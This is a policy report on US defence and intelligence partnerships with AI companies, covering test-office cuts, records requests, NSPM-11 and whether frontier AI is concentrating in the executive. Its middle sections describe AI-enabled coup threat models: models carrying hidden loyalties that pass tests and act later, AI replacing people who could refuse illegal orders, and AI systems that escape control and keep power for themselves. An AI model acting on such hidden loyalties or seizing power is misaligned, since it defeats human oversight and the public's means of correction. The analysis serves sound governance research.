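Congress set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the 1980s because the people who buy weapons have an interest in favorable test results. The armed services run the tests. The office approves their test plans for major systems, judges the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026) quotes a description of the office as "the last gate before technology gets to the field".

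In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant work that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of new systems, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by a further two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet the Senate's draft would give the office the new job of checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

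Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, told DefenseScoop just after the four awards of July 2025 that the cut "speaks for itself". She said that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on those contracts, and that published results suggested the four companies' models would not meet the usual standards for critical military work. She also pointed to Grok's praise of Hitler after xAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions. If a developer can push a model toward one view so easily, an adversary might be able to do so too.

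The original agreements paid for prototypes, and Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts might not need such an assessment. She argued that these did, because the Pentagon had announced them as a way to address critical national security challenges. Her complaint about speed became more serious once the Pentagon moved frontier models onto classified networks within months. The Grok episode is mainly a warning about services that a developer continues to run itself, since a company can't rewrite a model's instructions on an isolated network it can't reach.

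Testing has continued since Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office. The cloud providers and the Pentagon try out each new version of a model, and the NSA looks for security weaknesses. But the Pentagon's AI office both evaluates models and is responsible for spreading them across the armed forces, which gives it an incentive to approve them. The test office exists to offset that kind of incentive, and nobody has shown publicly that it can examine both traditional weapons and the new software with half the staff.

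### Public records and the press

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records and, if it refuses, sue without having to prove harm. This makes the Act the easiest route into court. A judge can order an agency to release records it has wrongly withheld, but cannot order it to change the conduct they describe. The law exempts classified material and confidential business information, and a contract between an AI company and the Pentagon is likely to contain both.

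The Intercept's lawsuit produced the first detailed public account of the 2025 agreements, including the plan to place OpenAI's engineers in military commands. The account appeared in September 2026, about 14 months after most of the agreements and six months after OpenAI's expansion to classified networks. Reporters were still waiting for the corresponding contracts with the other companies. The government had blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract. Outsiders would need that section to judge every other promise in the contract.

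The case also showed that a requester can do little about mistakes. When the government disowned the paper on "minimal refusal rates", The Intercept could only wait for the final text, and the government's lawyer gave no "definitive timeline" for it.

Other requesters have received less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that supplies generative AI to the military, and answered a request about the work with page after page entirely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. The housing department, a civilian agency, withheld more than 100 documents about its use of AI, some on the grounds that they were a "draft of AI prompt" or "deliberative AI input", according to the Revolving Door Project's summary of WIRED's reporting. The law contains no exemption by either name, though agencies can withhold some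 internal deliberations. If courts accept that prompts are deliberations, agencies will be able to withhold the best evidence of what officials ask a model to do.

Leaks have revealed more about operations than records requests have. Anonymous officials told reporters about Claude's part in the Venezuela raid and the Iran war, and about the NSA's use of Mythos. Such accounts come out quickly, but readers can't check them, and the people who leak usually have their own aims. Reporters also lost some of their everyday contact with officials in October 2025, when most large news organizations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules on gathering information.

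### Companies and their employees

In practice, a supplier may know too little to notice misuse. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with how Claude ran on classified networks.

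OpenAI says it monitors its own deployment and can end the contract if the Pentagon crosses a red line. That remedy is so drastic that it would be hard to use over a single doubtful search, and under NSPM-11, companies that repeatedly obstruct the government could lose all such work. Because it has money at stake, a company may also prefer not to look very hard for a breach that would oblige it to give up a customer.

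Microsoft has shown that a supplier can act against a military customer, though a foreign one. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had already been protesting against the company's work for Israel's military. The report prompted Microsoft to check its own business records. It found evidence supporting parts of the story and cut off some of the unit's services in September. If the customer had been an American agency using a classified network, journalists would have found the evidence much harder to get, and Microsoft would have risked retaliation from its own government for cutting it off.

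Employees have some power because good AI researchers are scarce. They used it most successfully in 2018, when they protested Google's Pentagon contract for Project Maven, and Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to build weapons. The Pentagon took the work to other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google later signed larger ones.

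Public and staff criticism may have had more effect on OpenAI's terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the February 2026 agreement had been "definitely rushed", and the company announced stronger wording on surveillance three days after signing. The timing doesn't prove that the critics caused the change, but OpenAI had previously presented the original text as adequate. In their briefs, the employees who supported Anthropic in court could tell judges how AI developers saw the government's measures, but not how the military was using any company's model.

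Engineers with security clearances who work alongside military users are the employees most likely to witness misuse. They can't lawfully tell a reporter or an uncleared manager what they see, but they can complain to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Their usefulness as a check therefore depends on how well those bodies work.

### What NSPM-11 asks agencies to produce

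When Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, he rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". This removed the government-wide list of prohibited uses, the yearly inventories of high-impact AI and the reports on waivers. Each agency's own policies stayed in force until the agency revised them. Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write replacements.

The most important is a policy for governing AI in national security systems, which the White House budget director and an interagency committee on such systems are to write. It must include requirements for "implementation and reporting", but the memorandum doesn't specify who should receive the reports. The White House says the policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", which leaves the budget director and the committee free to follow those rules loosely. The civilian rules call for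 testing and a written assessment before an agency uses AI in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, so a policy that followed them closely would restore part of what Biden required.

A classified annex and the updated weapons directive were due on the same day. By October 3, security agencies also had to submit for White House review standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. The testing methods are to be published only "where appropriate".

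All of these deadlines have passed. As of early December, there was no public report that agencies had issued the weapons directive, the governance policy, the testing methods or the risk strategy. They may have finished some of these without announcing it, and the annex is not expected to be made public. The Pentagon would have to brief the defense committees on a new weapons directive, but the memorandum does not require agencies to tell Congress about the other documents.

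### The case for internal oversight

The government holds that the proper overseers already exist. NSPM-11 describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the voters through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission, and it makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. These officials know the mission, have seen the intelligence, and can stop a misuse at once. A soldier who disobeys the law can face a court-martial, which no software company or newspaper can impose. Inspectors general and cleared congressional committees can look into secret programs without revealing them to China. A public register of military uses of AI would also tell adversaries what to prepare for.

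People who served under both parties accept much of this. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 weapons directive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that keeping humans responsible is the right way to govern military AI, and that NSPM-11 continues more of Biden's policy than its rhetoric suggests. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it makes sense to bring testing inside the security agencies if they build the means to do it independently and well.

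Horowitz and Nguyen also see weaknesses in the argument. Horowitz thinks accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that others will trust this White House to do so. Nguyen argues that the executive shouldn't decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance, and that Congress should write the limits into law. A chain of command is good at catching a sergeant or an analyst who breaks the rules, but it offers little protection against an improper order from the top, because everyone who might object works for the person who gave it. The government's case therefore depends heavily on the inspectors general, many of whom the administration has dismissed, and on the congressional committees, which rely on the administration for information.

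### Which checks are independent

One practical test of an overseer's independence is who can remove them. By that test, several watchdog bodies ultimately answer to the president, whose agencies they oversee.

| Overseer | Who can remove the people in charge | Power over a use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Voters | Can ban it or refuse to fund it |
| Federal courts | Congress, by impeachment | Can stop it if someone with standing sues |
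| GAO | Congress | Recommends changes |
| Inspectors general | The president | Recommend changes |
| Privacy board | The president, who dismissed three members in 2025 | Advises |
| Pentagon test office | The president; the defense secretary decides its staffing | Can delay full production of major weapons |
| Press and records requesters | Nobody in government | Can publish |
| AI companies | Their own boards and owners | Can refuse to supply, at a price |
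| Commanders and agency heads | Their superiors, up to the president | Can stop it at once |

Congress, the courts, the GAO and the press are independent of the officials they oversee. Inspectors general and the test office are independent of the program managers whose work they examine, but not of the president, and the defense secretary can limit both. The privacy board was meant to be independent of the whole executive, but in practice it has not been since January 2025. AI companies are outside the government but sell to it, so their judgment is independent only to the extent that they can afford to lose its business.

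The executive decides what to classify, and an agency can use a model for months before any of the four independent bodies hears of it. By law, the Pentagon must promptly notify the defense committees when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons. No comparable public rule requires an agency to tell them that it has begun using a frontier model to choose targets or to search Americans' data.

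## Do the partnerships concentrate the most capable AI in the executive?

An agency that uses a frontier model in secret has an advantage over the bodies that oversee it. The advantage is small if those bodies and the public can use equally good models, but it could grow large if they can't. Some researchers fear that an advantage that large could one day help a president, a general or the head of an AI company seize power.

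### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, make the fullest case for this fear in their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that a leader who wants to rule illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the state running, and will fail if enough of them refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours.

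A general who receives an illegal order today can refuse it, and so can the officers below. AI could remove this protection if it became good enough to do the jobs of soldiers and officials. A head of government could then replace them with AI systems that put that one person's instructions above the law, and nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. The replacement could happen openly, since commanders may well see a machine that always follows orders as an improvement.

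The people who build a model could also give it a hidden loyalty. It would behave well in every test and act on that loyalty only later, perhaps once the armed forces depended on the model. Few people would need to be involved, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and could pass the loyalty on to them.

A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. The paper's extreme case is one person with "millions of superintelligent AI systems", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Such systems would outperform the best humans at nearly everything. Exclusive access would also help a leader weaken a democracy slowly, for example by "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards".

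In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson added a longer-term concern. Rulers have had a reason to treat their citizens well because countries have needed healthy, empowered citizens to stay competitive, and that reason would weaken if AI did most of the work. Davidson also pointed out that democracy has been the exception in history and that military coups are common where people can get away with them. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Davidson's estimate of the risk as about 10 percent over 30 years. This is one researcher's judgment, which can't be checked against a record because no past coup has depended on AI.

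### The paper's safeguards and the actual contracts

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to follow rules against helping with a coup, and to include those rules in their government contracts. They also propose rules for governments that buy AI. The American partnerships meet some of these proposals better than others.

| Safeguard proposed in the paper | American partnerships in late 2026 |
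|---|---|
| Models and contracts rule out help with a coup | OpenAI's published terms require lawful use, but no public clause mentions seizing or keeping power |
| Independent testers look for hidden loyalties | Agencies and cloud providers test new models, but have published no results on loyalty |
| The armed forces buy AI from several suppliers | The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
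| Nobody can direct enough military AI to stage a coup alone | No public rule limits this |
| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | NSPM-11 forbids "ideological bias", and agency heads judge whether suppliers comply |
| The legislature can examine frontier AI projects | Congress receives reports and briefings, but has no known early access to models |

A contract clause against coups would be easier to reconcile with "any lawful use" than Anthropic's red lines were. Seizing power is illegal, so a model that refused to help would not be refusing anything the Pentagon claims a right to do. Deciding whether a particular request is illegal is harder. In the middle of an operation, a model trained to refuse might reject a request that an agency's lawyers had approved.

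In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), interviewer Daniel Filan asked about the drawbacks of AI that puts the law first. Laws are often vague, and a system that waited for legal certainty in a real emergency could do harm. Whoever trained the model to interpret the law would also gain some political power. A model would avoid much of this if it left ordinary disputes to lawyers and refused only flagrant requests, such as planning the arrest of legislators on their way to a vote. That narrower rule would do little against a leader who broke the constitution in small steps, each backed by a legal opinion.

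### Objections to the argument

A more basic objection is that concentrated power doesn't have to end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from it must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's explanation is that AI has replaced the people whose jobs let them correct the leader. This has not happened in the partnerships described so far, where an analyst who asks Claude for a summary, or an officer who approves a target that a model has ranked, can still refuse an illegal order. The objection is therefore strong against any claim that today's contracts make a coup likely, but much weaker against the same claim about a future force in which AI systems have replaced most of those officers and analysts.

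A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. A system capable of taking over a country for its user could keep the power for itself, and the user would already have dismissed the people who might have stopped it. This risk should deter a careful leader, especially since developers still struggle to control their best models. A reckless or desperate leader might try anyway, and the attempt could leave the country ruled by an AI that nobody controls.

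Current models also can't do everything a coup requires. They can write code and sort intelligence, but a coup still needs people to control the streets, because armed forces do not yet have enough robots to do it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about more advanced systems, so the dispute is mainly about timing. They argue for acting early because contract terms and habits of oversight are easier to set before an agency depends on the technology.

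### Four measures of concentration

It is easier to judge how far the partnerships have already concentrated AI by considering four things separately: how long the government has a model before the public does, how many others have it at the same time, how much less it refuses for the government than for the public, and how widely agencies use it.

#### Time lead

The NSA has the clearest lead over the public. It can review covered models before even the developers' trusted partners get them. It reportedly used Mythos Preview in April 2026, roughly two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. In August, one of its top officials said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

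Most other security staff lag behind the public in access to capable AI. The White House acknowledged this in NSPM-11 by ordering agencies to catch up, which would be unnecessary if the executive branch already controlled the best AI.

#### Exclusivity

No public evidence shows that any American agency has a more capable general-purpose model than anyone outside government. Even Mythos Preview went to about 40 organizations, most of them companies. Claude Gov is available only to agencies, but Anthropic described it as better suited to their documents and languages, which does not mean it is more capable overall.

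NSPM-11 could change this. It lets agencies customize models or build their own when a commercial product doesn't meet their needs, and orders them to set up exchanges for sharing models and data. It also calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities that can run the next generation of AI. An agency with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of a model that the public can use only a little at a time, which would give it an advantage even though both use the same weights.

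#### Removal of refusals

Government users can probably get help that the public can't, since Claude Gov refuses less with classified material and the Pentagon wanted OpenAI models that rarely refuse. Outsiders can't tell how large the difference is, because no one has published a comparison of how the government and public versions respond to the same requests.

A low refusal rate is also a poor guide to the risk of a coup, because a model that readily summarizes secret files could still refuse to help cancel an election. Testers would have to give the model such requests directly, and they could publish how often it refused without revealing anything about military operations.

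#### Scale of use

Agencies use the models widely but, as far as the public record shows, mostly for routine work. About half a million people use GenAI.mil, a site meant for paperwork, nearly every day. Use by people at every level is in one way the opposite of concentration, because it gives junior staff abilities that only a commander's office might otherwise have had.

The number of users can be misleading, however, because a few systems may influence the most important decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that AI shifts authority by determining which data and options reach a commander. An officer may keep the formal right to decide while choosing from a list that software has already narrowed. Whoever can change that software's instructions then has some of the officer's power. One way to measure this shift would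 be to count how often commanders choose an option the system ranked low or left out, but the Pentagon has not published such figures.

### A timeline for one model

Suppose a company finishes a model with exceptional hacking ability on day 0 and uses it internally for 30 days. It then gives the government the full 30 days of access that the June order allows. Trusted partners then get the model 30 days before the public does, and the Pentagon meets its target of offering new models to its staff within 30 days of public release. The lengths of the internal and partner stages are assumptions, since the order sets no length for the partner stage and the company's 30 days alone with the model are hypothetical.

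| Day | What happens | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company finishes the model | Selected employees |
| 30 | The government's review begins | Evaluators from the NSA and other agencies |
| 60 | The early release begins | Trusted partners, such as software companies and power utilities |
| 90 | The company releases the model | The public, including members of Congress, judges, opposition parties and reporters |
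| 120 | The Pentagon's 30-day target falls due | Military staff, through GenAI.mil |
| Later | The Pentagon approves it for classified networks | Intelligence analysts and commanders' staffs |

The company has the model 90 days before the public, and the government's evaluators have it 60 days before the public. Most military staff get it 30 days after the public, which is 90 days after the evaluators. They could use the public version on their own computers as soon as it is released, but not with sensitive data.

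These assumptions favor the military. ChatGPT Mil arrived about 200 days after OpenAI announced it, and a similar delay here would postpone staff access to about day 290. Access on classified networks could take even longer, judging by the 18 months Forecast International gives for GPT-4.

Congress and the courts have no stage of their own. In the June order, Trump told officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not mention Congress or the federal courts, although foreign hackers have attacked the networks of both. Congressional committees might get a classified briefing on what the model can do, but they couldn't try it before day 90 unless the company and the government chose to include them.

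Opposition parties also have no formal early access. Neither does the president's party, but its leaders appoint the people who run the agencies that do. Between days 30 and 90, officials could in principle use the model to search for flaws in a rival's computers, and the rival could not use it to find and fix those flaws first. This would be a crime, and there is no evidence that anyone has done it. Investigators would depend on the reviewers' access logs, which the executive keeps.

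The sequence of access would change sharply if the company never released the model. The June order applies only when a release is planned, so the company could keep the model without offering it for review. If the company shared the model with trusted partners but never released it more widely, the Pentagon's 30-day target would never take effect. Company staff, government evaluators and a few partners would then keep their lead indefinitely, while most soldiers, members of Congress and voters would have nothing comparable.

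### Do the companies hold more power than the state?

This possibility became more serious in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources and reports that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Many employees no longer think these models can be released safely, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. There is also public evidence of a gap. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproven for more than 150 years.

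By this account, the most capable AI is concentrated inside the companies. The executive gets the newest models only if a developer offers them, and the public waits longer. Some of the people Mills interviewed see a solution in keeping frontier intelligence inside the companies and giving others access only through products for business, science and other fields. That might reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would also leave a few company executives to decide what everyone else, including the government, could do with the technology.

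*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their next-generation system and, without effective oversight, begin using it to consolidate power. They would not need a government contract, and a pre-release review would not catch them because they would be using the model before any planned release.

A company still lacks most of what it would need to rule. It has no army or police, and the government can search its offices, restrict its exports or threaten it with the Defense Production Act. In June, a Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models within days. A company with a long enough lead in AI might find ways around such pressure, but nothing in the public record suggests that any has tried.

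Keeping a model secret inside a company also doesn't guarantee control over it. Mills reports that the strongest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A small group with sole access to the best model may therefore be less powerful, and more dangerous to others, than it appears.

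The worst case in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument combines the two kinds of power, with a developer supplying the capability and a political leader the authority. The partnerships bring the two closer by putting company engineers inside military commands. Under NSPM-11, the security agencies also help the companies protect their data centers and vet their staff. Vetting could keep out spies and people who want to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but it could also give the agencies informal influence over who works on the most important models.

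### Elon Musk on both sides

Elon Musk's companies already have many of these connections. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sells Grok to the Pentagon. It also launches military and intelligence satellites and provides satellite communications that armed forces depend on. Musk owns X and spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. He then led the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, until May 2025. The Pentagon gave xAI its prototype agreement less than two months after he left. Annett and Giordano note that Hegseth was at SpaceX when he announced in January 2026 that Grok would come to the Pentagon's networks.

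These facts show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that Musk's political role won the contract. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards with the same ceiling, and the Pentagon had good reasons to want a fourth supplier. Musk and Trump also quarreled publicly in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk responded that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. A company that supplies rockets, communications and AI would be much harder to exclude than Anthropic was, because switching to another AI model would not replace the rockets and communications.

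An owner's opinions can also affect a model. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering contentious questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions. Anyone could see this happen and xAI seems not to have intended it, so it was not a hidden loyalty in the sense of *AI-Enabled Coups*. Users found it quickly because millions of them could test the public version. On a classified network, only people with clearances could notice similar behavior, and they may not be looking for it. There is no public evidence that Grok for Government favors Musk.

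### What spreads power and what gathers it

Public release does the most to spread power. Once a model is on sale, a congressional aide, a newspaper or an opposition lawyer can use much the same AI as a government analyst, though without the analyst's secret data. Open weights spread access further because no company or government can withdraw them. But developers can keep their best models in-house, and the public could then neither buy access to them nor download them.

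The effect of having several suppliers is harder to judge. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends competition because it limits the damage from a hidden loyalty in one company's model. However, with eight companies to choose from, the Pentagon can drop one that objects to a use, which makes each company less able to restrain an ambitious government. The paper's other safeguards would have to make up for this, especially a rule against one person directing too much military AI, but the United States has no public rule of that kind.

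A single joint project would probably be worse than the current partnerships. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private developers that could eventually take over most of the largest training runs. It acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, but notes that rising costs are already leaving the technology in very few hands. The current partnerships stop well short of a joint project, since the companies still train their models separately and compete for customers.

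Excluding suppliers concentrates power in the executive because it lets officials choose which companies may participate. Breaking Defense summarized the message of NSPM-11 to the AI industry as "Uncle Sam wants you — unless you're Anthropic", and noted that the memorandum allowed a waiver for the NSA's use of Mythos. An official who can both bar a company and grant exceptions has more influence over it than one who must apply a fixed rule. The company has a reason to please that official even when no law requires it to.

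The unpublished testing framework adds to this discretion. It could affect how companies develop advanced AI as well as how they release it, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that federal agencies had been sued amid allegations that officials could use the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI. No public evidence shows that officials have done this. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access, and the public would lose one of the few official testers that still publish their findings.

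An "any lawful use" term removes a limit on what the executive can do with the models it has, but it doesn't give the executive better models.

For now, the forces spreading access to capable AI are stronger than those concentrating it in the executive. Most government users have less capable models than the public, and the best models belong to companies. The executive has gained more discretion than capability. It decides which suppliers to exclude, helps choose who gets a covered model early, and can keep its reasons secret. That discretion would become much more valuable if companies shifted toward keeping models internal, because no public release would end the government's lead.

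### Would a state without these models be weaker?

Supporters of the partnerships can reply that it would be more dangerous for the government to fall behind. A government that couldn't understand or match a company's best model would struggle to enforce the law against that company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the fear that anyone who controlled a superintelligent system could escape political checks, which applies to a company's chief executive as much as to a president. It also describes a fear that advanced AI, combined with China's industrial base, could help China take a commanding lead. Foreign state hackers will act whether or not Congress has agreed on rules, and an NSA that sees a new model early has a better chance of protecting American networks against attacks that use it.

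This is a strong argument for giving the government good models and letting it test new ones early, but not for limiting early access to the executive branch. The threat from China is not a reason to keep the testing framework secret from Congress, or to prevent the GAO from examining a model during the same 30 days as the NSA. Rivals would learn little from knowing that cleared congressional staff had tried the model.

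Congress would need people able to do this work. It had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The GAO now employs some specialists in science and technology. A company worried about serving only one branch could give these specialists access without a new law, because the June order makes participation voluntary and does not forbid developers from also showing a model to Congress.
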